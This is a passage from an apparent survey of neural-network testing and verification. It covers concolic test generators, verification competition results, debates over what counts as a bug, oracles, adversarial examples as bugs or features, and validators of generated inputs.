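Gopinath and colleagues built an early test generator of this kind, DeepCheck. They tried it on a network for recognizing handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons. The network was 92% accurate, which is low for this task.

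Straightforward concolic execution was slow even here. The conditions were simple, but the expressions were so long that even a single unknown pixel could be hard to solve for. DeepCheck therefore does most of the algebra while it runs the network. For every neuron, it keeps a list of coefficients that show how much each pixel contributes to the neuron's output, and sets the whole list to zero if the neuron is off. At the end it has a linear formula for the score of each digit.

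The tool then makes one pixel unknown, keeps the other 783 at their original values, and asks the solver Z3 for a value that meets three conditions:

1. Every neuron stays on or off, as it was for the original image.
2. A different digit gets the highest score.
3. The value is within the range allowed for a pixel.

Gopinath and colleagues tested ten training images, one of each digit. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the label on its own. The images of 2, 3 and 6 had one each, and the image of 7 had 47. Across the ten images, 126 of the 7,840 pixels could change the label this way. The true number may be higher, because DeepCheck holds the pattern fixed and so misses any pixel that, like x1 in the running example, changes the label only by switching neurons on or off.

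DeepCheck can also use the coefficients to choose which pixels to try first. It ranks the pixels by coefficient times pixel value, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the current label. On the image of a 3, the only pixel that worked was 21st in this ranking, while a scan from the top left corner took 346 attempts to reach it.

Gopinath and colleagues tested changes to two pixels by trying all 741 pairs of the 39 highest-ranked pixels in each image. Between 48 and 651 pairs changed the label, depending on the image. For nine of the ten images, the four highest-ranked pixels included a pair that changed the label.

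A later tool used a general-purpose symbolic execution engine instead, and it was slow. *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translated networks into Java and ran them in Symbolic PathFinder, an established tool for Java programs. With one unknown pixel in an image of an 8, it took 54 seconds to find that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 changed the label to 9. On a 15-layer network for small photographs, the usual software labeled 100 images in 0.1 seconds, while Symbolic PathFinder took 32 minutes just to run the network on them. Usman and colleagues expected that making all the pixels unknown at once would not scale.

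### DeepConcolic: solving for coverage

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, used a solver for a different purpose. Their tool, DeepConcolic, creates inputs that raise coverage and checks the labels only afterwards. For neuron coverage, it works as follows:

1. Write one requirement for each neuron as a formula stating that some test input switches the neuron on.
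2. Cross off the requirements that the existing tests already meet.
3. Run the existing tests to find the one that comes closest to meeting a remaining requirement. This is the test that gives the neuron the highest sum before ReLU, after scaling to make different layers comparable.
4. Solve for a new input that switches the neuron on, leaves all neurons in earlier layers as they were, and is as close as possible to the chosen test.
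5. Keep the new input if it lies within a set distance of an image whose label is known.
6. Repeat until every requirement has been met or the tool has given up on it.

A separate robustness check then compares the label of each new input to that of the nearest image with a known label. If the labels differ, the tool reports a failure.

Suppose the only test for the running example is (0.6, 0.3), which leaves the second neuron off with a sum of −0.1. The neuron switches on when x1 + x2 exceeds 1. If distance means the largest change to either input, the nearest solutions lie just beyond (0.65, 0.35). Adding one of them, (0.66, 0.36), as a test raises neuron coverage from 50% to 100%. The score for this input is 0.28, so the label is still A and the robustness check reports nothing.

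Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on two networks, starting from a single image each time. They measured distance either as the largest change to any pixel value or as the number of pixels changed. For the second measure, they replaced the linear program in step 4 with a different optimization method.

| Network | Distance measure | Neuron coverage | Tests with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
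| Handwritten digits | Largest change | 97.60% | 13.93% |
| Handwritten digits | Number of pixels | 95.91% | 0.53% |
| Small photographs | Largest change | 84.98% | 0.79% |
| Small photographs | Number of pixels | 98.63% | 5.59% |

From a single image, DeepXplore covered 81% to 83% of the neurons in the digit network and 78% to 83% in the other network. But it finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a 12-hour limit.

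The two sets of digit tests have nearly the same coverage, but label changes were 26 times as common in one as in the other. The limits on what counted as a failure were also generous. Every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or up to 100 pixels could change by any amount. Some failures were much closer to the original image, with only one pixel changed or no pixel changed by more than 1/255.

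The requirements can also describe something other than neurons. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs with very different outputs. They measured the network's sensitivity to small changes as the change in output divided by the change in input. For one digit image, a million random pairs gave ratios up to 3.23, while their method found ratios up to 10.38.

Guo and colleagues argue that concolic testing is limited by its "relatively shallow representation" of what a network does, because it has focused on whether individual neurons are on or off.

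### Concolic testing of Transformers

DeepCheck and DeepConcolic depend on ReLU. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also use attention, which is much harder for a solver. A Transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens. For each token, an attention layer scores every token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from the tokens. The conversion, called softmax, uses exponentials.

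The concolic tester for Transformers builds on PyCT, a concolic execution tool for ordinary Python programs. For each number that depends on an unknown, PyCT stores the current value and a formula. Every comparison involving such a number gives the tool a condition to reverse. In *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, Yu, Chi and Chen (2024) extended PyCT to several kinds of network, including recurrent ones, which read their input in steps.

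Their worked example shows that this approach can explore branches that have little effect on the network's label. In a small recurrent network, a number has the value 0.948 and the formula 1.028 + 0.1·x. The Python code for the next activation function first checks whether that number is 0. To take that branch, the solver sets x to −10.28, which lowers the network's confidence in its label from 0.681 to 0.552 but does not change the label. The branch comes from how somebody wrote the function, and a network's code can contain many like it.

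In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) made three changes to handle attention and the number of branches.

**Plain Python.** Standard software computes attention on whole arrays at once, which hides the individual comparisons from PyCT, so Hong and colleagues rewrote attention with lists, loops and single numbers. Most of the branches in the rewritten attention come from a loop that finds the highest score in each row. The code subtracts this maximum from the scores to keep the exponentials from overflowing. The subtraction cancels out of the weights, but the comparisons in the loop show which token has the largest weight, and reversing one of them gives the largest weight to a different token.

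The solver cannot handle exponentials, so PyCT calculates them from the current values and treats the results as constants. This makes the later formulas approximate, so the tool runs every proposed input through the original network and reports it only if the label changes.

**Ranking by influence.** Instead of taking the branches in the order they arise, the tool first tries those likely to affect the label. It uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output by replacing its value with values from other images. The influence of a branch is the average for the neurons connected with it. Long paths are expensive to solve, so the tool balances influence against length:

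priority = (1 − α) · log₁₀(influence + ε) − α · log₁₀(path length + 1)

Here α sets the balance between influence and path length, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The main experiment uses α = 0.6, so ten times the influence offsets a path about 4.6 times as long.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the search with two tokens, 2 and 1, and make the first an unknown, v. Leaving out a common factor, the attention scores are

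- first row: 3(v + 1)² and 6(v + 1)
- second row: 6(v + 1) and 12

At v = 2, the first row is 27 and 18 and the second is 18 and 12, so the first score is higher in both. Reversing the comparison in only the second row requires 12 > 6(v + 1) and 3(v + 1)² ≥ 6(v + 1), so v must be −1 or less. The solver returns v = −3, and running the network on that input gives the label 8 instead of 9.

### Results and limits of the Transformer tester

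The main experiment used five classifiers for small photographs, three Transformers and two convolutional networks (an older type of image classifier). For each of the first 100 test images, the tool had 900 seconds and could change one of the image's 3,072 numbers, each of which is one color value of one pixel. Hong and colleagues compared the tool with differential evolution, a black-box search that uses only the network's outputs and repeatedly combines and alters its best attempts.

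| Network | Parameters | Labels changed, black-box | Labels changed, concolic | Mean seconds, black-box | Mean seconds, concolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 | 867 | 470 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 | 830 | 272 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 | 820 | 327 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 | 712 | 500 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 | 603 | 439 |

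The concolic tester changed the label in 300 of 500 cases, and the black-box search did so in 75. The concolic tester succeeded in 236 cases where the black-box search failed, and the black-box search succeeded in 11 where the concolic tester failed. The concolic tester's times exclude the SHAP calculation, whose running time Hong and colleagues did not record.

The black-box search is a weak baseline. It does not use the weights, and its success rate leveled off near the end of the 900 seconds, possibly because it had reached its limit on runs. The comparison does not include a gradient-based search, which, like symbolic execution, uses the weights. When only one number can change, a tester could even try all 256 values that an ordinary image file can store. The closest test in the evaluation gave random values to the pixel chosen by SHAP, which changed the label in 1% to 5% of cases.

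The ranking made less difference than the solver. On the two-layer Transformer, with a longer time limit, the tool changed 56 of 100 labels when it took branches in the order they arose and 60 when it ranked them. Ranking also cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds. Nearly all of this benefit seems to come from avoiding long paths. With α = 1, which ignores influence and prefers short paths, the tool also changed 60 labels, with a median time of 239 seconds. With α = 0, which uses influence alone, it changed only 40.

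The three Transformers are also small, with fewer than 400,000 parameters each, and Hong and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. They counted any change from the network's original label as a success, without checking the old or new label against the true one. They also kept images that the network had already misclassified, so if it mistakes a frog for a cat and the altered pixel makes it answer "frog", that counts as a success too. The 300 cases are therefore label changes, and the count does not show how many of them are bugs.

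### What verifiers can settle

A verifier can start with rough bounds on each neuron instead of going through the patterns one by one. When each input of the running example's seed can move by 0.1, h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h2 between 0 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, just short of the positive score that label A needs. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h1, at (0.7, 0.4), with the highest h2, at (0.9, 0.4), and no single input produces both.

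The verifier then splits the problem in two, with the second neuron on in one half and off in the other. This gives the minimum scores of 0.2 and 0.3 found earlier and completes the proof. The first neuron is on throughout the range, so it needs no split. In a large network, good bounds can show that most neurons stay on or stay off throughout the range, so the verifier can skip a huge number of patterns.

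The best current tools run a tighter version of this method on graphics processors, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Zhang and Sui's entry, ACT, which combines fuzzing with verification, settled 1,558.

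Counterexamples are easy to check except when they lie very close to the border between labels. In the running example, the exact score at (0.9, 0.5) is 0, so the label is B. But in standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 comes out slightly below 0.4, which makes the score slightly positive and the label A. Adding the numbers in a different order gives a score of exactly 0 and the label B again. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the allowed range but let the output miss its condition by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that needs this allowance earns full points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

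Wrong proofs are harder to detect because there may be no known counterexample to expose them, so some of the problems have answers known in advance. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying it. The winner had one such result, and an unfinished tool had 955. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that another program can check.

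Verification has become much faster on small networks. One set of problems uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that compute turning advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. The original attempts to verify them took seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem. The competition's largest network, a full-size VGG16, has 138 million parameters, though some of its problems let only one pixel vary.

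Transformers remain difficult here too. The two image Transformers in the competition were cut down to two and three layers to make verification feasible. They label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks with 10,000 images each and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, including 14% of the images for one network, and produced neither a proof nor a counterexample for them.

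## What counts as a bug in a trained network

The concolic tester for Transformers changed a classifier's label in 300 of 500 attempts. To show that one of those label changes is a bug, a tester has to establish five things:

1. The input belongs to the task.
2. The tester knows the correct output for it.
3. The network's output differs from the correct one.
4. The failure has a cause that somebody can correct.
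5. The failure could matter when people use the system.

A reported failure is an input that the testing tool counts as wrongly handled. It becomes a confirmed failure if people judge that the input is valid and the network's output is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a confirmed failure is enough to count as a bug, or whether it must also have a correctable cause, occur in real use, or both.

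### Objections and replies

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a person who knows the field can confidently give one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is not valid for a classifier of animals, but a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be valid, as long as people recognize a dog. Fuzzers of ordinary programs rightly report crashes on invalid inputs such as broken files, because an ordinary program can respond correctly by returning an error, as a square-root function can when it receives a negative number. A classifier with only animal labels has no correct answer to give for a car, so any fault lies in the larger system that let the picture through.

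A tester needs the correct output only for the input being tested, and a person can often supply it by looking at the input, even without a written rule for the task. When there are too many inputs for a person to check, test generators infer the correct outputs from something already known, and these inferences can be wrong.

A trained network can give a wrong output and still meet its requirements. Zhang and colleagues define a machine learning bug as an imperfection that causes a gap between existing and required conditions. One misread photograph is not such a gap if the network still reaches its required accuracy. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* likewise treats errors as tolerable as long as their share stays within a set limit, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning as readily as a bug.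 But tolerated errors are still errors, and a driving system could meet its accuracy requirement even if every photograph it misread showed pedestrians.

The objection to looking for a correctable cause is that nobody can point to the wrong weight. Developers usually retrain the network on more data, often including the generated tests. Retraining counts as a repair if the network then also handles similar unseen inputs without getting worse on other inputs. Researchers often skip that check. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* examined 30 papers from leading software engineering venues and found that 21 did not improve the network's correctness, robustness or ability to generalize, although 19 of those 21 generated new tests.

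Finally, the condition that a failure could matter in use may exclude almost nothing by itself, because almost any picture could turn up somewhere. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) offers a way to narrow it for security research, which is to require anyone who studies a particular kind of attack to describe, at least in rough outline, at least one realistic situation in which somebody would have a reason to carry it out.

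### Where the correct answer comes from

The easiest oracle to apply, which DeepHunter used, gives each mutated input the label of its seed. If a mutation changes what the picture shows, this oracle can raise a false alarm or miss a failure. For example, if a mutation turns a 5 into a 6 and the network still outputs 5, the tool records a pass. Any mistake in the seed's label also carries over to all its mutated copies.

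DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks as its oracle, so it misses mistakes that the networks share, and these can be common. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered images so that one network gave a chosen wrong label. A second network of the same design, trained separately, gave the same wrong label in 52.1% of cases, so comparing the two would have missed more than half of these mistakes.

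*DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form of a metamorphic relation. If p is a correct program, f_I is a change to its input and f_O is the matching change to its output, then for every input i

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))

The sine function, for example, satisfies sin(−i) = −sin(i), so a program for sine that violates this by more than a rounding error has a fault. A program that passes this check may still be useless, since one that always returns 0 also passes. *DeepRoad* applies the idea to driving by changing the weather in a scene and requiring the steering to stay the same. Unlike the rule for sine, this relation has no proof. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that it assumes new weather leaves the meaning of the scene unchanged.

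A tester can also write a specification, for example that a vehicle must never steer toward an obstacle within ten meters. A specification works well for the cases its author thought of. The one in the running example requires the label A for every x2 up to 0.6, but nobody has justified the 0.6, so a counterexample from a solver would not by itself show that the network is wrong.

### DeepTest's steering angles

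DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving systems, shows how much can depend on the oracle. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used it to test three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition. Each network takes camera images and returns a steering angle of up to 25 degrees left or right, scaled to between −1 and 1.

The simplest relation would require the same angle before and after a change such as added fog. But a car can safely follow a road at slightly different angles, so this rule would raise many false alarms. Tian and colleagues instead accepted the output for an altered image if

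(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

The human angle is the label of the original image. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the network's angles and the human angles on unaltered images. The constant λ sets how much larger the error may be on an altered image.

Tian and colleagues call this a metamorphic relation, but it is an inherited label with a tolerance, because it compares the network's output with the seed's human label. The tolerance is wide. The Chauffeur network had an MSE of 0.06, so λ = 5 allows a squared error of up to 0.3, which is an error of about 0.55 on the scale, or almost 14 degrees.

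Rotating or shifting an image can change the correct steering angle, so for simple changes like these, Tian and colleagues counted failures only at settings where the network's mean squared error stayed within a limit, ε, of its error on the original images. But if a network steers badly on every image with a certain amount of blur, its average error rises and the filter discards that setting, even though this could be the network's most serious weakness. They did not apply the filter to fog, rain or the images from a coverage-guided search, which combined several changes.

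The table shows how the number of reported failures depends on λ, with ε at 0.03.

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5 and reported 6,339 erroneous behaviors. One network, Rambo, produced 4,112 of them in fog, which suggests one large weakness rather than thousands of separate ones.

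Tian and colleagues then checked the reported failures by eye and found 130 false alarms, or about 2%. The rate was 8% for simple changes and under 1% for fog. In one false alarm, the tool had shifted the image by 50 pixels in each direction and the network's steering angle was still safe. Tian and colleagues describe the check as subjective and approximate, and they were judging their own tool. If their judgments were right, about 6,200 of the reports were real failures.

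Some evidence suggests that the cause is correctable. Tian and colleagues retrained one network, Epoch, with added fog and rain images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original images. This suggests that the training data lacked such weather. But Tian and colleagues split one set of images at random for training and testing, so the result doesn't show how the network would do on another road.

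The evidence about real use is weaker. The fog and rain came from Photoshop filters, and the networks did not steer a real car. Whether one wrong steering angle would cause a crash depends on how the network responds to the next few images and on braking, which these networks did not control.

### Three views of the word "bug"

One view is that a network has a defect whenever a tiny change to an input changes the label the network assigns. If two pictures look the same to people, they have the same correct label, so a network that labels them differently must be wrong about at least one. A tester can identify this error without knowing which label is correct or what inputs users will send, and an attacker can search for such inputs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that these label changes reveal a fundamental difference between how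 networks and people work, even on tasks where they are equally accurate.

Taken literally, however, this view makes every useful classifier defective, because some nearly identical inputs have different labels wherever two labels meet. In the running example, the label is A at (0.8, 0.499) and B at (0.8, 0.501), and even a perfect classifier would have such pairs at the true border. The view therefore has to exclude inputs near the true border, which requires knowing roughly where that border is.

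Other researchers count a failure as a bug only if the input can arise in use, because a system can't fail its users on inputs it never receives. Guo and colleagues include operating conditions in their definition of an inference error. Riccio and Tonella regard pixel changes, which cameras rarely produce unless they malfunction, as more relevant to security than to ordinary function.

Repairing unlikely failures can also do harm. One of Crawford and colleagues' networks labeled 94.1% of ordinary small photographs correctly, but only 0.7% after an attack that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, raised accuracy under attack to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 87.8%. Errors on ordinary photographs therefore more than doubled, from 5.9% to 12.2%, which makes the retrained network a worse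 choice for a product that nobody attacks.

This view makes it hard to decide which inputs can arise. Tian and colleagues cite a fatal Tesla crash, reported in July 2016, in which the camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky. A tester who kept only likely scenes might have left that one out, so the choice of scenes has to take into account possible harm as well as probability.

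Under the remaining view, a bug is a cause that a developer can locate and repair, since the point of a bug report is to get something fixed. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) traces bugs to the program that builds the model, the way a product uses the model, or the underlying framework. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) presents a benchmark with a buggy and a fixed version of the application for each bug. Accuracy varies from run to run, so when a bug affects only accuracy, the benchmark's developers run each version about ten times and compare the averages. A difference between those averages is much stronger evidence of a bug than a single misclassified image.

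Keeping the terms "confirmed failure" and "fault" separate means that a dangerous failure can count as a bug before anybody knows how to fix it. Developers can then decide what to fix first by how likely and how harmful each failure is.

### Are adversarial examples bugs or features?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that such examples often exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see.

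They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the two labels written as y = 1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

- **Useful features:** the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- **Robustly useful features:** the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.

Suppose cats are labeled y = 1 and dogs y = −1, and two features each equal 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The first measures ear shape, which the allowed changes can shift by at most 0.1, so y · f(x) never falls below 0.9. The second measures a faint texture, which the allowed changes can shift by 1.5, so an attacker can push y · f(x) down to −0.5. Both features are useful, but only ear shape is robust. Ordinary training rewards a network equally for using either feature.

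To test whether networks really use such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, and alter the photograph slightly so that the network gives it that class.
3. Relabel the photograph with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the relabeled photographs only.
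5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with dogs labeled as cats and so on. Yet the new network scored 63.3% when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. It scored 43.7% when a fixed rule set the target, so that all dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned only what people see in these photographs would give every dog that wrong label and score close to zero. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the true labels of ordinary photographs.

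On this account, the network has not malfunctioned. Its developers trained it for accuracy, and it learned to use every pattern that helped.

The online journal Distill published six replies. The dispute is about what the result means rather than whether it can be replicated. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two of the commenters replicated the relabeling experiment and that no attempt to do so failed. Crawford and colleagues have since repeated it, with scores of 62.0% and 33.4%.

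Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are "just bugs". He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others of the same design. The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8%. He then repeated the relabeling experiment with these images, using a fixed rule to assign wrong labels. A network trained on the relabeled images scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the wrong labels set by the rule, so it had learned from the visible content of the images and learned nothing useful from the alterations.

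Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images were all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran then trained a larger network. It was robust after one pass through the training data, but by the time it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. In this case a developer can identify the fault, the memorization of wrong labels, and prevent it by stopping training earlier.

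Two other replies looked for different explanations of the relabeling result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features explained at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one experiment where the target labels were chosen at random. He found no evidence of this when the labels followed a fixed rule. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabeled, and it still did well on ordinary test images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answer that a network's mistakes can carry useful information. If a network calls green pictures frogs, a new network trained on its labels learns to connect green with frogs, which often helps. They also say they meant to claim only that fixing bugs will not get rid of all adversarial examples,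 not that adversarial examples can't be bugs.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and ran them on the altered images. If an alteration barely changed the copies' average output, they classed the image as an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to one network. If the output changed a lot, the alteration had probably affected a feature that all the copies used. The table gives the share of successful attacks that changed the copies' output by less than 10% of the typical difference between the two classes. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that favors weights that still work well after small shifts.

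| Largest change to any pixel | Adversarial bugs, ordinary training | Adversarial bugs, SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The smallest changes therefore mostly expose blind spots, and larger ones mostly exploit shared features. Blind spots and shared features also need different repairs. SAM reduced the share of blind spots, but the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

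Blind spots may also cause fewer problems in practice. Random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes restored the original label for 85.7% of the images built to fool only one network, but for 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. A camera that moved slightly might therefore avoid many blind spots. Crawford and colleagues caution that blind spots and ordinary adversarial examples probably lie on a continuum.

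The cause of adversarial examples is still an open question. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that a major cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with the earlier theory about fragile features by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop these features, so it stores fewer features and they interfere less.

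### Four hard cases

If half of a group of people read a handwritten digit as a 7 and half read it as a 9, neither answer from a network is a confirmed failure, even if a tiny change to the image makes the network switch between them. But such digits occur in real handwriting, and a bank could require its system to pass them to a clerk. A system that reads the digit as a 7 instead of passing it to the clerk would break that requirement, whichever digit the writer meant.

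An animal classifier shown a picture of a car answers "horse", but no other animal would have been right either. If the classifier is part of a phone app that accepts any photograph, the lack of a check for pictures without animals is a fault that a developer can locate and repair. If it only sorts a zoo's portraits of its animals, it may never receive a picture of a car, and the check may not be worth building.

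In the NEUROSPF test, changing one pixel of an 8 made the network answer 9. If people still read the changed image as an 8, this is a confirmed failure. A damaged camera or an attacker could change that pixel, but the failure may otherwise be very rare. To look for the cause, developers could train a few more copies of the network. If the copies still answer 8 for the changed image, the failure is probably specific to the original network, and a different training method might remove it.

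The running example labels the point (0.8, 0.51) B and the seed (0.8, 0.3) A. Nobody has said where the true border lies. The table gives three possible rules that all fit the seed and the four training examples. The network outputs A at (0.8, 0.45) and B at (0.8, 0.51).

| True rule for A | Correct label at (0.8, 0.45) | Correct label at (0.8, 0.51) | Where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
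| x1 is greater than x2 | A | A | (0.8, 0.51) |
| x2 is below 0.5 | A | B | neither |
| x2 is below 0.4 | B | B | (0.8, 0.45) |

More labeled examples near the border would help a tester choose between the rules. If a test generator uses the seed's label, it reports (0.8, 0.51) as a failure under all three rules and never reports (0.8, 0.45).

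## Are generated inputs valid, and are their labels still right?

A tool that gives each mutated image its seed's label assumes that the image is still valid and that its correct label has not changed. The second property is called label preservation, and a valid image can lack it.

Suppose a tool mutates an image of a handwritten 5, and the network no longer classifies it as a 5. The tool reports a failure, but the mutation may have made the image an unreadable smear, which is invalid and has no correct label. It may also have produced a clear 6, which is valid but has a new label, so a network that outputs 6 is right. The report is correct only if people can still read a digit in the image and the network misclassifies that digit.

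### How automatic validators work

An automatic validator checks whether an image resembles the training data. It is usually a variational autoencoder, the encoder and decoder pair that SINVAD uses to produce images. Testers train it on the same images as the network under test, so it learns to compress and rebuild similar images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so the validator marks an image as invalid if the reconstruction is poor.

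The tester still has to decide how poor a reconstruction must be before the validator rejects the image. Riccio and Tonella compared two validators that set this threshold differently. SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error on the training images and fits a gamma distribution to those errors. The tester then chooses what share of ordinary images the validator may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, or one image in 10,000.

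The other validator, DAIV, has a decoder that gives a mean and a spread for each pixel, so it can estimate how probable the original image is. It also needs a second dataset of images known to be invalid. For handwritten digits, this is a set of clothing pictures. DAIV uses the probability threshold that best separates the two datasets.

Neither validator checks whether the label is still right. An image of a 5 that has turned into a perfect 6 looks just like the training data, so both would probably accept it.

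For text, a language model can check both validity and the label at once. *XMutant* (2025) describes a fuzzer that changes words in film reviews and has ChatGPT-4o-mini classify each changed review five times as positive, negative or invalid. But the validator is another trained network, which can also make mistakes.

### Invalid tests that raise coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced a validator called DAIV and used it to check tests from DeepXplore, DeepConcolic and DLFuzz. DLFuzz adds faint noise to an image to change the label the network gives it and to activate new neurons. On eight networks for reading handwritten digits and house numbers, DAIV rejected 42% of the tests on average.

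The share of tests that the validator rejected depended heavily on the type of mutation. It rejected over 90% of the handwritten digits when DeepXplore altered a small rectangle, but below 1% when DeepXplore added small black patches. For DLFuzz, the rejection rate was 36% to 46% on three of the digit networks and below 1% on the fourth. The validator rejected every test from DeepConcolic.

Invalid tests can make a test set look more thorough than it is. In an ordinary program, an invalid input mostly runs the error-checking code, so it adds little to the coverage of the rest. A network has no separate error-checking code. In a digit-recognition network with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons (69%), and 100 invalid ones covered 35. Together they covered 42 (81%), though some of that increase may come from having twice as many tests.

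The effect was larger for k-multisection coverage, which counts how many sections of each neuron's normal range the tests reach. On the same network, DeepXplore's valid tests reached 11.3% of the sections, and all its tests reached 58.8%. Across all the networks, tools and criteria, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. A fuzzer that keeps any input that raises coverage will therefore keep many invalid images.

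Dola and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the validator's estimate to the quantity that DeepXplore maximizes:

new objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ · p(x)

Here p(x) is the estimated probability of the image x, and λ sets how much that probability counts. The change produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits and cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same autoencoder guided the search and determined which images counted as valid, so the experiment shows only that a search can be guided to produce images its validator accepts.

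Results can vary greatly with the choice of validator. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a model that calculates the probability of an image directly. It rejected all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, while the autoencoder had rejected fewer than half. Both validators distinguished ordinary digits from clothing almost perfectly, but that is an easy task and does not establish how much faint noise makes a digit invalid. Both also rejected every image from DeepConcolic. Dola and colleagues did not ask people to judge those images, so the result does not show that symbolic execution produces unrecognizable digits.

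### What 220 people saw

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge inputs generated by five tools. These were DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations, which changes values inside an image generator, and DeepJanus, which moves the control points of Bézier curves. The three tasks were classifying handwritten digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

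Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task and, except for DeepJanus, 20 for ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella could not use DeepJanus on ImageNet because they found no suitable model of such complex pictures. The expected label was always "5" for the digit tasks and "pizza" for ImageNet. Two people looked at each image and either chose a label or answered that the image did not belong to the task. In total, 220 people took part.

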